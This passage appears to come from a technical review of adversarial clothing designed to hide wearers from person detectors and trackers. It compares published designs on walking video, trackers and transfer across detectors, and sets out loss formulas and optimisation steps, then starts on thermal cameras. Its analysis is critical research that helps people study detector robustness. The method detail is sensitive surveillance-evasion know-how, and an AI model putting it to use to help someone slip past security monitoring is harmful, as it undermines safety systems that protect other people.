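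For these ratings, each volunteer looked at a drawing of a shirt on a screen, and the AdvCaT picture showed only the version computed for Faster R-CNN. Nobody tested whether a guard or a passer-by would pick out someone wearing a real outfit, with matching trousers, in a street. A camouflage suit can look natural as a garment and still stand out in an office. The main experiments on AdvTiles measure only how the detector performs, so the evidence that the clothing looks natural is the pictures.

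People also disagree about what looks natural, and surveys are slow, so one group has tried automating them. Xie and colleagues had 20 volunteers score car patterns and gave the same images to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI. With a plain request, the model's average scores matched the volunteers' poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 across seven kinds of pattern. One pattern that the volunteers ranked sixth came second in the model's ranking. After the team added reference images and step-by-step instructions, the correlation rose to 0.93. They then trained a smaller network on 5,000 of the model's scores and added its rating to the loss, so that the optimisation could improve appearance and evasion together. The optimisation may, however, produce patterns that the network rates highly but people don't find natural.

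Another 2026 design avoids the question by using a shirt that stays black until the wearer heats it.

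## Results on people who are walking

A person walking past a surveillance camera stays in view for several seconds, and a detection in a single frame can set off an alarm. The share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer therefore overstates how often the wearer could walk past without setting off an alarm.

Suppose clothing hides its wearer in 86.2% of frames, the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured on real garments, and suppose the outcome in each frame is independent of the others. The chance that a clip of $n$ frames contains no detection is then $0.862^n$:

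| Frames in the clip | Length at 25 frames per second | Clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 86.2% |
| 10 | 0.4 s | 23% |
| 30 | 1.2 s | 1% |
| 180 | 7.2 s | practically none |

Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same stride, angle and light. A detector therefore tends to miss the wearer for a while and then find them for a while. The real clips in this test had about 180 frames each (3 seconds at 60 frames per second). If the frames had been independent, the clothing would have had to hide the wearer in about 99.5% of them to leave 39.6% of the clips without any detection. In the other 60.4% of clips, the detector found the wearer in about 23% of frames on average, or roughly 0.7 seconds out of 3.

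### Designing an outfit for a whole walk

Zhou and colleagues made a shirt, trousers and a hat, and computed the pattern on videos of a walking figure instead of single images. At each step of the optimisation, the program prepares its videos as follows:

1. It animates a human figure. Nine key poses make up one walking cycle, and the program fills in twelve frames between each pose and the next. With one starting frame, that gives a loop of 109 frames, in which the figure moves forward at about 1 metre per second.
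2. It drapes a shirt and trousers over the moving body with HOOD, a neural network already trained to predict how cloth moves. The softness, bending stiffness and density of the cloth change at random, and the stiffest cloth resists bending about 20,000 times as much as the most flexible. The program pins the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body so that the clothes do not slide. The hat is a rigid dome.
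3. It places a camera 4 metres away, on any side of the figure and 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, and keeps it there for the whole clip. The background comes from a pool of 2,000 photographs.

The program then runs YOLOv3 on every frame and combines the results into one number:

$$L_{seq} = \sum_{t} w_t L_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L_t}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L_k}}$$

$L_t$ is the detector's confidence in the box that best overlaps the wearer in frame $t$. The weights $w_t$ add up to one and are largest for the frames in which the detector is most confident. The factor $\gamma$, which the team set to 2, determines how much more weight those frames get.

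The weighting favors high-confidence frames fairly mildly. In a 109-frame clip where the detector's confidence is 0.9 in one frame and 0.1 in the rest, the 0.9 frame gets about five times the weight of any other. That is only 4.4% of the total weight, compared with 0.9% if all frames counted equally. The weighting matters more when high-confidence frames come in groups, as they usually do in video.

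### Three ways to score a clip

The team reports three measures, all with a detection threshold of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.1:

- **Frame success** is the attack success rate of each clip, averaged over all clips.
- **Worst-tenth confidence** is the detector's average confidence in the tenth of each clip's frames where it is highest. The paper calls it CVaR, for "conditional value at risk", a term from finance. A lower figure is better for the wearer.
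- **Clean clips** are those in which the detector misses the wearer in every frame.

For the digital comparison, the team rendered 432 clips for each design. It tested its own outfit, the 2021 generated picture, the 2022 texture, the 2023 camouflage (AdvCaT) and F&F, a 2023 attack on software that tracks people through video.

| Design | Frame success | Worst-tenth confidence | Clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|
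| 2021 generated picture | 40.9% | 85.3 | 4.2% |
| 2022 texture | 80.7% | 48.5 | 36.8% |
| AdvCaT | 40.8% | 86.5 | 4.2% |
| F&F | 28.6% | 91.2 | 2.8% |
| New outfit, digital | 94.7% | 22.0 | 73.6% |
| New outfit, real clothes | 86.2% | 51.6 | 39.6% |

Frame success fell by less than 9 points between the digital and physical tests, while the share of clean clips fell by 34 points. The worst-tenth figure helps explain the difference. In the tenth of real frames where the wearer was easiest to find, the detector's confidence averaged 0.52, well above the 0.3 threshold and slightly above the 0.5 that many other tests use.

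The physical result rests on few clips. The main text mentions 200, but the supplement lists 192, divided equally among four versions of the outfit. The complete version therefore had 48 clips, and the reported 39.6% corresponds to 19 of them. If the clips were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 54%. Each clip lasts only 3 seconds and shows the wearer from one starting direction, so a longer walk past the same camera would probably be clean less often.

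The team filmed only its own designs, so every figure for the four rivals comes from rendered video.

### What the hat, the weighting and the cloth contributed

The other three filmed versions each left out one part of the design, so they are the study's closest equivalent to control garments.

| Version | Frame success, digital | Frame success, real | Clean clips, digital | Clean clips, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
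| Complete | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Without the weighting over the sequence | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| Without the cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

Without the weighting, frame success on real clothes fell by 15 points, to a rate that would look respectable in most earlier papers. But the number of clean clips dropped from 19 to 2, and the unweighted version failed in nearly every clip. The choice of measure matters because the two versions differed much less in their average effect than in their effect over a whole walk.

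The cloth simulation raised frame success the most, by about 30 points on real clothes. Without it, only one of the 48 clips was clean.

The effect of the hat is more surprising, because a hat is small and the shirt and trousers already cover most of the body. Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise a person. The camera position probably matters too, since a camera pointed steeply down captures a lot of the hat and less of the trousers. The team didn't compare the patterned hat with a plain one, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the head. They also didn't test the hat with a camera at eye level.

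The paper also claims that its outfit is less sensitive to fabric than its rivals. In digital tests, the outfit succeeded in 91.0% of frames as stiff denim, 90.1% as cotton and 92.2% as light chiffon. But no rival's score varied by more than about 4 points between fabrics, so the rivals were nearly as stable, though their scores were lower. The three fabrics also came from within the range that the program had used for optimisation, and the real clothes were all polyester.

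### Cameras above head height

Many security cameras hang from ceilings or poles, but most earlier designers worked with a camera at about eye level. Zhou and colleagues tested the designs at four steeper angles, again on rendered video. The table gives frame success.

| Design | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 generated picture | 22.5% | 38.5% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| 2022 texture | 67.1% | 80.6% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
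| AdvCaT | 21.0% | 40.3% | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| F&F | 7.3% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 52.5% |
| New outfit | 87.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

The new outfit performs best at every angle tested, but the team optimised it for exactly those angles. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which design would work best against a camera at eye level, and the paper reports no test at that height.

All four rival patterns also improve as the camera rises, by 25 to 45 points. Four different patterns are unlikely to all suit a view from above by chance. YOLOv3 may simply be worse at recognising people from there, in which case ordinary clothes would also score higher at 70 degrees, and some of the new outfit's success would be due to the camera angle. A test by Huang and colleagues shows roughly how large this effect can be. When they rendered people from 60 degrees above, the detector missed those in ordinary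 clothes in 6% of images on a sunny day, 26% in fog and 31% on a clear night.

The real filming is hard to match to the rendered angles. The supplement gives a camera height of 2.5 to 3 metres, a starting distance of 3 metres and an angle of 65 degrees, plus or minus 10. From there, a camera looks down at the middle of a person 1.7 metres tall at only about 29 to 46 degrees. To reach 65 degrees, the wearer would have to come within roughly a metre of the point below the camera. Perhaps the wearer walked towards the camera during the clip, but the paper does not describe the route.

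Modest changes in camera height affect some designs. In digital tests by Wang and colleagues, AdvCaT hid the figure in 47.0% of images with the camera 5 degrees above the horizontal, but in only 20.5% at 15 degrees. Random camouflage hid it in 22.7% at 15 degrees, so AdvCaT had no measurable advantage at that angle. AdvTiles fell only from 98.8% at 5 degrees to 88.9% at 30.

Clothing can also work less well when the camera looks almost straight down. Huang and colleagues simulated cameras 10 metres away at every pitch from level in front, over the top of the head, to level behind. Their clothing hid the figure almost completely up to 60 degrees, but in only 57.3% of frames between 80 and 90 degrees, where the head and shoulders block the view of the torso. The 2021 and 2022 designs stayed above about 75% in that range. Huang and colleagues advise operators to mount cameras at more than 45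 degrees as a natural protection, but neither Zhou's figures nor their own results support this, since their clothing's success rate was still close to 100% at 60 degrees.

*VFACamou* presents its camouflage as a defence against drones, which can film from high above, but its simulation placed the camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. Those angles suit a drone flying low or far away.

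### The distance and overlap limits

The simulated camera stayed 4 metres away, so the program did not optimize the pattern for 10 or 20 metres. The real clips began at 3 metres, and the team did not test longer distances, so the 86.2% applies to someone passing close to the camera.

Digital success could not have fallen at higher IoU limits, because every success at a limit of 0.1 is still a success at 0.5. Yet the paper also takes the rise as a sign that the detector fails both to recognise the body and to locate it.

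Huang and colleagues' results show how much the measured success rate can depend on the IoU limit. They dressed a figure in plain white and ran YOLOv2 with several limits. The clothing counted as hiding the figure in 14% of images at a limit of 0.1, 17% at 0.5, 42% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.9. The detector found the figure in most images, but hardly any of its boxes fitted closely enough to pass the strictest limit.

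### How other teams filmed their clothes

Tests on real people differ in their thresholds and in many other ways, including how the wearers move. Some of the best-known results come from wearers who were turning on the spot rather than walking.

| Test | Who wore the clothes | Movement and place | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One person, with one or two companions in ordinary clothes | Walking side by side or at different distances, indoors and outdoors | Phone |
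| Hu and colleagues, AdvCaT | Three men | Turning slowly, indoors and outdoors | 1.55 m high, 3 m away |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two people | Turning in a circle; also walking towards and away from the camera | 4 m away for the turning test |
| Zhou and colleagues | Number not given | 3-second clips from 12 directions, indoors and outdoors | 2.5 to 3 m high |
| *VFACamou* | One person | Changing posture and distance outdoors | Drone |
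| Huang and colleagues | Number not given | Six kinds of movement, indoors and outdoors | Security camera, 3 m high indoors and 5 m outdoors |

A turning test shows the garment from every side, which a short walk does not. However, the wearer's arms and legs barely move and the distance to the camera stays the same. The frames are also spread evenly over all directions, whereas a passer-by may show the camera one side for several seconds. If the garment works poorly from that side, the detector will find the person for most of the walk, even if the garment's average success rate over the full circle is high.

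Zhou and colleagues give a walking speed for the simulated figure but not for the real wearer, and neither Huang's paper nor *VFACamou* gives one. Speed affects how the cloth moves and how much the picture blurs. *VFACamou* used only one wearer, so that person's body shape and way of walking could also account for part of the result.

Xu and colleagues' footage includes companions in ordinary clothes, so viewers can check whether the detector was working in that scene. Most later tests lack this check.

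### Walking is harder than standing still

Huang and colleagues filmed ten videos with a fixed security camera, five indoors and five outdoors. In each, the wearer stood, turned round, swung their arms, walked, ran and crept along. The detection threshold and IoU limit were both 0.5. The table shows how often the detector found the wearer, so a lower figure means the clothing worked better. AdvReal is an earlier design from the same group.

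| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2021 generated picture | 75.4% | 79.2% | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.5% | 72.9% |
| 2022 texture | 8.4% | 21.7% | 61.3% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 16.8% |
| AdvReal | 14.4% | 23.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| New design | 8.7% | 17.6% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 7.5% |

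Ordinary clothes never hid anyone, so the differences come from the patterns. The 2022 texture hid a person standing still as well as the new design did, but when the wearer walked, the detector found them in more than half the frames. A test of only standing and turning would have rated the two designs almost equal.

The comparison may favour the new design, which the team computed for the YOLOv5 detector. According to the paper, the team used the patterns that the rivals' designers had published, and chose YOLOv2 for the main digital comparison because it was the only detector the rivals had in common. If the team printed those same files, the rival clothes were tested against a detector they were not designed for.

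Of the movements tested, the new design hid the wearer least well during walking, when the detector found them in 35.6% of frames. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the swinging limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's recognisable shape. This explanation fits the arm-swinging result but not the running one. A runner's limbs swing at least as much as a walker's, yet the detector found the runner less than half as often. Motion blur might explain the lower detection rate for running, but the paper doesn't test this.

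### Following a person between detections

Many video systems use a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into one path per person and usually keeps a path open for a while after the detections stop. A person the detector finds once and then misses for a second may therefore stay on the operator's screen. Trackers can also help the wearer, because many ignore a new person until the detector has found them in several frames.

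*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) calculated how often an attack must fool the detector to hide an object from a self-driving car's tracker. If the tracker keeps a path open for 60 frames, or 2 seconds at 30 frames per second, the detector must miss the object for at least 60 frames in a row before the path disappears. The paper translates this into a success rate above 98.3% (59 out of 60) and notes that no earlier attack had come close. If frames were independent, even a garment that succeeded 98.3% of the time would get through 60 frames without a detection only about 36% of the time.

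Huang and colleagues designed their loss to produce long unbroken gaps in detection. Zhou's formula gives extra weight to the frames with the highest confidence, whereas theirs gives extra weight to any frame that follows a run of hidden frames. Apart from a factor that changes slowly with time, the weight after $k$ hidden frames in a row is $1 + \lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is a setting. A detection after 20 hidden frames therefore adds much more to the loss than a detection after two. The change raised digital frame success on YOLOv5 from 82.8% to 85.4%.

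On rendered video of a road junction, with the camera 4.5 metres up, the longest gap in YOLOv2's detections was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. At 25 frames per second, 11 frames is less than half a second, far too short to make a tracker lose someone if it keeps lost tracks for 60 frames. The team then ran four trackers and compared the computed clothing with ordinary clothes.

| Tracker | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, computed | Longest loss, ordinary | Longest loss, computed |
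|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 7.7% | 56.7% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSort and ByteTrack depend on the detector's boxes, and both lost the wearer for much longer than 11 frames. This may be because a tracker that has dropped someone needs several new detections before it starts another track. QDTrack also compares people's appearance from one frame to the next, and the clothing did not lengthen the longest period for which it lost the wearer. SiamRPN++ starts from a picture of the target and searches each new frame for something similar, without using a person detector, and a loud, unchanging print does little to stop it.

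## Whether a garment works on detectors it was not designed for

A wearer can seldom count on meeting the detector that the designers used to compute the pattern. Cameras are not labelled with the software they run, an update may replace that software, and two shops with the same camera may run different programs. Some black-box attacks refine a pattern by showing it to the target detector many times and watching the scores, but a passer-by never sees those scores. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, add that repeated attempts may give the attacker away. The designer therefore has to rely on transfer, meaning that a pattern computed on one detector also works on others.

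### What detectors have in common

Teams usually train their detectors on MS COCO, a collection of about 123,000 everyday photographs, so the detectors learn what a person looks like from the same pictures. Teams also tend to choose from a handful of standard backbones. The backbone is the first part of the network, and it turns a picture into a coarse grid of features such as edges, textures and body parts. A pattern that distorts these features can disrupt every detector built on the same backbone.

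The last part, the head, turns the features into boxes and scores, and its design varies between detectors. YOLO detectors and SSD score all their candidate boxes in one pass. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region. FCOS has no preset box shapes and scores each point partly by how close it is to the centre of an object. DETR and its descendants use a transformer, a network that relates each part of the picture to the others, and output a short list of boxes with no need to remove duplicates. A pattern that exploits a weakness in one kind of head may have no effect on another. Two detectors of the same design can also differ, because separate training runs end with different weights.

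### A grid of patterns and detectors

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tested transfer systematically. They computed rectangular patterns on 10,000 COCO photographs of people, much as Thys and colleagues had done, but with a different loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E} \sum_i \max(S_i + 1,\, 0)^2$$

Here $S_i$ is the raw score of candidate box $i$, before the detector converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A positive score means the box probably holds something. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box with a score of 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing because its score is already safely low. The program therefore tries to lower the score of every box that the detector might report, instead of only the strongest.

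The team pasted each pattern onto people in COCO photographs and measured the detectors' average precision. A lower score means the pattern hides people better. The table shows half of the results. It includes two versions of Faster R-CNN, one that searches for regions at a single resolution and one that searches at several.

| Pattern pasted on the person | Faster R-CNN, single | Faster R-CNN, several | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
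|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Random colours | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Computed for Faster R-CNN, single | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Computed for Faster R-CNN, several | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Computed for YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Computed for YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Computed for YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

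The pattern computed for YOLOv2 beat both Faster R-CNN patterns on nearly every detector, including the ones those patterns were computed for. The Faster R-CNN patterns transferred poorly to YOLO detectors. Covering the torso with a plain grey rectangle, as a control, lowered YOLOv3's score from 81.6 to 65.6. The single-resolution Faster R-CNN pattern lowered it to 57.6, only 8 points below the rectangle. The team also tested a crop from Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks rather like the YOLOv2 pattern, but it did not consistently beat the grey rectangle.

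The other half of the grid repeats the test on the same four detectors after the team retrained them from scratch. The YOLOv2 pattern worked slightly better on the retrained YOLOv2, where average precision was 7.5. The YOLOv3 pattern lost much of its effect. Average precision rose from 17.8 on the original YOLOv3 to 36.1 on the retrained copy, even though the copy was the weaker detector on unaltered photographs. Wu and colleagues write that all the patterns transferred well to the retrained models, which overstates the result for the YOLOv3 pattern. Knowing that a shop runs YOLOv3 may therefore not be enough to choose an effective pattern if the shop's supplier trained its own copy.

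Averaged over all eight detectors, the pattern computed for three detectors at once lowered precision to 21.2. This was better than either Faster R-CNN pattern but worse than the pattern computed for YOLOv2 alone, which lowered precision to 18.1.

On another photograph collection, Pascal VOC, a pattern computed to hide people lowered the average precision for people from 83.3 to 5.5. A pattern computed to hide buses lowered it to 16.0, and plain grey lowered it to 35.8. So part of the effect does not depend on what the detector has learned about people in particular, which may help explain why patterns work on detectors they were not designed for.

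### Posters and sweatshirts

Wu's team then printed ten patterns as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, two distances and two poster heights, for a total of 630 photographs including controls. The poster made for YOLOv2 lowered average precision the most, and the version of Faster R-CNN that searches at several resolutions was barely affected. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, although the team had computed no pattern for it or for any other detector without preset boxes. The team suggests that a poster hides the centre of the body, which FCOS depends on, but the control posters hid it too and FCOS still detected the people holding them.

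The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, so its effect depends on the exact arrangement of the pattern as well as its colours and shapes. A pattern computed from the Inria pedestrian photographs did very well on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors than the one computed from COCO, which has far more varied scenes.

The team printed eight sweatshirts and took 40 photographs of one person wearing each, from the front and back, at two distances, in ten locations. The sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs, though with only 40 photographs each, the true rate for a single shirt could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. These sweatshirts did not work well on other detectors. Even FCOS, which the posters had fooled easily, mostly found the wearer. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because a printed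 sweatshirt looks more like the clothes in FCOS's training photographs than a poster does.

Tiling a pattern over the whole sweatshirt did not make it less effective, and larger patterns worked better than small ones. Adding thin plate spline warps to the optimisation made the garments less effective, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it improved their T-shirt. One difference is that Xu's warps came from film of a real shirt, while Wu's program generated random ones.

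The team also tried to find out why the printed patterns were weaker than the digital ones. It printed 20 photographs of people on paper, dressed these "paper dolls" in paper patterns and photographed them. The dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters had. Because a flat paper doll avoids nearly all the difficulties of a real body, the team attributes most of the loss to the camera's pixelation, compression and automatic corrections.

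The University of Maryland's project page *Invisibility cloak* (2019), styled as a clothing advertisement, says that the patterns on its pullover evade "most common object detectors". The team's own photographs show only that the pullover evaded one detector about half the time.

### One T-shirt for two detectors

Xu and colleagues found even less transfer. In their digital test, a T-shirt pattern computed for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN succeeded in only 10% to 13% of frames on the other detector. They counted a frame as a success only if the wearer's score fell below the threshold. Average precision also reflects smaller drops, which may explain some of the difference from Wu's results.

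They therefore designed a pattern for both detectors at once. The obvious way is to minimise the average loss over the two, but the program can then make good progress on the easy detector and neglect the hard one. Their formula lets the weights change:

$$\min_{p} \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert w - \tfrac{1}{N}\right\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\, g(p)$$

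Here $p$ is the pattern, $N$ is the number of detectors, and $\phi_i(p)$ is the average loss on detector $i$, which is high while that detector still finds the wearer. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. $g$ is the total variation, which keeps the pattern smooth. The program seeks the pattern that does best under its worst-case weights. The middle term penalises weights that are far from equal, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of that penalty.

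Suppose the loss is 0.8 on Faster R-CNN and 0.2 on YOLOv2. If $\gamma$ is 0, all the weight goes to Faster R-CNN. If $\gamma$ is 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and if it is 10, they are 0.53 and 0.47, which is nearly a plain average. As the pattern gets better against Faster R-CNN, the weights become more equal.

| How the team computed the pattern | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on YOLOv2 |
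|---|---|---|
| For that detector alone | 61% | 74% |
| For the other detector alone | 10% | 13% |
| For both, with equal weights | 32% | 60% |
| For both, with the formula above | 47% | 53% |

The formula raised success by 15 points on the harder detector and lowered it by 7 on the easier one. A wearer who might meet either detector would probably accept that trade, but the combined pattern is clearly weaker on each detector than a pattern specialised for it. All these figures come from the digital test. The 57% and 47% that the team measured on real shirts are for patterns each computed for a single detector. The team also tested the combined pattern only on the two detectors used to compute it, so the results don't show whether it works on a third.

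### Getting more out of a single detector

Suitable detectors can be hard to find, and optimising against several takes time. T-SEA tries to get the same benefit from just one. (Its first author is not the Huang of AdvSerial.) The paper compares computing a patch to training a network on too little data. A network trained that way memorises its examples, and a patch computed on one detector picks up that detector's peculiarities. Huang and colleagues borrowed three remedies from network training:

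- **Varied pictures.** The program crops, flips, rotates and recolours the photographs slightly, within limits that keep them realistic.
- **Varied detector.** Many backbones consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. At every step, the program leaves about half of these corrections as they are and multiplies each of the others by a random number between 0 and 2. The patch therefore never meets exactly the same detector twice.
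- **Holes in the patch.** Nine times out of ten, the program covers a random square of the patch, 40% as wide as the patch itself, with a flat colour. No small area can then carry the whole effect.

They also shrank the patch during optimisation from 0.2 to 0.15 of the size of the person's box, which favours coarse shapes that survive shrinking, and reduced the step size more slowly.

They pasted the patches onto the Inria test photographs and ran eight detectors on them. The table shows the average precision across the seven detectors not used to compute each patch. When YOLOv2 was the detector used to compute the patch, a plain grey square left the average for the other seven at about 75.

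| Detector used to compute the patch | 2019 method | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.5 | 9.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.2 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.2 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.3 | 19.6 |
| SSD | 51.6 | 19.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.8 | 10.9 |

The detector a patch is computed on matters about as much as the method. A T-SEA patch computed on YOLOv3 transferred worse than the 2019 method's patch computed on YOLOv2. On YOLOv2, the smaller patch and the new step size alone lowered the figure from 36.5 to 16.6, which was most of the gain. The separate effects of the three remedies, measured on YOLOv5, are less clear. The paper labels its baseline as the improved version of the old method, but the figures are identical to those of the unimproved 2019 method, so some of the gain credited to the remedies may come from the simpler changes.

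The patch computed on YOLOv5 also worked less well against that detector on pictures from real security cameras. It left YOLOv5 with an average precision of 1.4 on the Inria photographs but 38.7 on 559 images of people from surveillance footage. Average precision across the other seven detectors was about 20 on both sets of images.

T-SEA mostly tests patches pasted into images. Its only physical test is a demonstration in which YOLOv5 and SSD fail to detect a person holding up an iPad that shows the patch. Wang and colleagues later covered a rendered outfit with copies of the T-SEA patch, which hid the figure from YOLOv5 in 94.6% of images, compared with 62.1% for copies of the 2019 patch. They do not name the detector used to compute the T-SEA patch in their main text, so this may not be a test of transfer.

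### Five detectors and one printed outfit

Evidence of transfer from real clothes is scarcer. Zhou and colleagues designed their shirt, trousers and hat using only YOLOv3. They then ran the same footage through four other detectors, with a confidence threshold of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.1 throughout. Every row except the last comes from rendered video.

| Design | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | YOLOX | SSD | Deformable DETR |
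|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 generated picture | 41.2% | 37.6% | 34.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| 2022 texture | 80.9% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| AdvCaT | 41.3% | 40.1% | 48.2% | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| F&F | 29.3% | 27.2% | 40.5% | 26.9% | 29.8% |
| New outfit | 94.7% | 95.0% | 84.8% | 87.7% | 91.1% |
| New outfit, real clothes | 86.2% | 84.1% | 80.9% | 69.6% | 62.8% |

On rendered video, the new outfit worked almost as well on YOLOv8 and Deformable DETR as on the detector it was made for. On real clothes, it lost 4 points on YOLOX, 11 on YOLOv8, 18 on SSD and 28 on Deformable DETR. Simulation can therefore predict transfer more accurately for some detectors than for others. The drop on Deformable DETR is more worrying for a wearer because many newer detectors also use transformers.

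The 2022 texture did slightly better on SSD and Deformable DETR than on the detector it was computed for, though it fell from 80.9% to 55.0% between YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. Part of its success on SSD may have nothing to do with the texture, because SSD shrinks each frame to 300 by 300 pixels, which leaves little detail of a person. The comparison includes no ordinary clothes, so it doesn't show how often SSD misses people anyway. It also omits the share of clips without any detection for the other four detectors.

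### Newer detectors

The newest tests include later YOLO releases, mostly on rendered figures. *VFACamou* computed one texture on Faster R-CNN and another on YOLOv8, and tested both on eight detectors with a threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.1.

| Detector tested | Texture computed on Faster R-CNN | Texture computed on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0% | 53.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6% | 78.7% |
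| RetinaNet | 89.7% | 58.0% |
| FCOS | 95.6% | 68.5% |
| SSD | 78.4% | 57.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3% | 24.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3% | 13.6% |

The texture computed on YOLOv8 hardly worked on YOLOv9, the next release in the series, so a texture may not work even on a closely related detector. The texture computed on Faster R-CNN did about as well on YOLOv8 as YOLOv8's own texture. The table has no row for ordinary clothes, but the older designs in the same test are a rough substitute. On YOLOv9, the 2019 pattern and AdvCaT both scored below 0.2%, so YOLOv9 almost never missed the figure for reasons other than the texture. On SSD, the older designs scored between 25% and 61%, which suggests that SSD is easy to defeat or often misses people whatever they wear.

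The 2022 texture scored only 27% to 39% on YOLOv8 in *VFACamou*, against 55.0% in Zhou's test, even though *VFACamou* used the more lenient threshold. The two teams rendered different poses and camera heights, which may explain the gap.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also tests detectors up to YOLOv9, but its text and table are inconsistent about which axis lists the detectors used to compute the patches. If the text is right, YOLOv2 fell to an average precision of about 1 or less on the Inria photographs whichever detector was used to compute the patch, while Faster R-CNN never fell below 28, so fooling YOLOv2 is weak evidence that a patch will fool other detectors. If the table's labels are right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 defeats all eight detectors almost completely, which would be far better transfer than any other team has reported.

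AdvTiles covers the newest detectors. Wang and colleagues tested its camouflage digitally on ten, including YOLOv13, YOLO26 (released in 2026) and two descendants of DETR. A version computed using YOLOv8 succeeded against FCOS in 97.2% of images, against YOLOv5 in 75.8% and against YOLO26 in 63.2%.

The clearest test of computing one pattern on several detectors comes from clothing for thermal cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* compared a pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone with one computed on YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together, testing both digitally on nine other detectors.

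| Detectors tested | Computed on YOLOv9 alone | Computed on three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv11 | 50% to 58% | 76% to 80% |
| Mask R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN | 40% to 43% | 70% to 73% |
| DETR, DINO, DDQ, DAB-DETR (transformers) | 26% to 31% | 70% to 81% |

The single-detector pattern worked best on other YOLO detectors and worst on transformers, as one would expect if it had learned features of the YOLO design. Optimising against one detector from each of the other two families as well removed most of the difference. This combined pattern did better than the single-detector one on every detector tested, whereas Wu's three-detector pattern, which included no transformer, did not beat the best single-detector pattern. The team reports that the combined pattern was also clearly better on real clothes. Zhu and colleagues also found that optimising against several detectors raised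 success on unfamiliar ones, in this case detectors that combine a colour camera with a thermal camera.

Zhou, Wang and the *VFACamou* team tested only detectors that look for a fixed list of object types. They did not test open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a written description names, or commercial detection services. Their results therefore do not include a success rate for the closed software that a shop might buy with its cameras.

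## Clothing that hides people from thermal cameras

Printed clothing can fool only cameras that record visible light. Thermal cameras form images from heat, so they also work in the dark. Security systems use them at night, and some self-driving cars use them alongside ordinary cameras.

### What a thermal camera records

Every object gives off infrared radiation. A thermal camera measures how much arrives from each direction and draws it as a shade of grey, usually brighter for warmer surfaces. The amount depends on two properties of the surface:

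$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

$M$ is the power radiated per square metre, $T$ the temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ a constant. The emissivity, $\varepsilon$, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. A shirt surface at 30 °C (303 K) radiates about 14% more than a wall of the same emissivity at 20 °C (293 K). That is a large contrast for a camera that can register differences of a few hundredths of a degree.

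Ink barely changes either property. Red and blue polyester reflect different parts of visible light, but on the same shirt they have nearly the same temperature and an emissivity of about 0.9, so a thermal camera records a plain grey shirt. (Dark dye does warm up more than pale dye in strong sun.)

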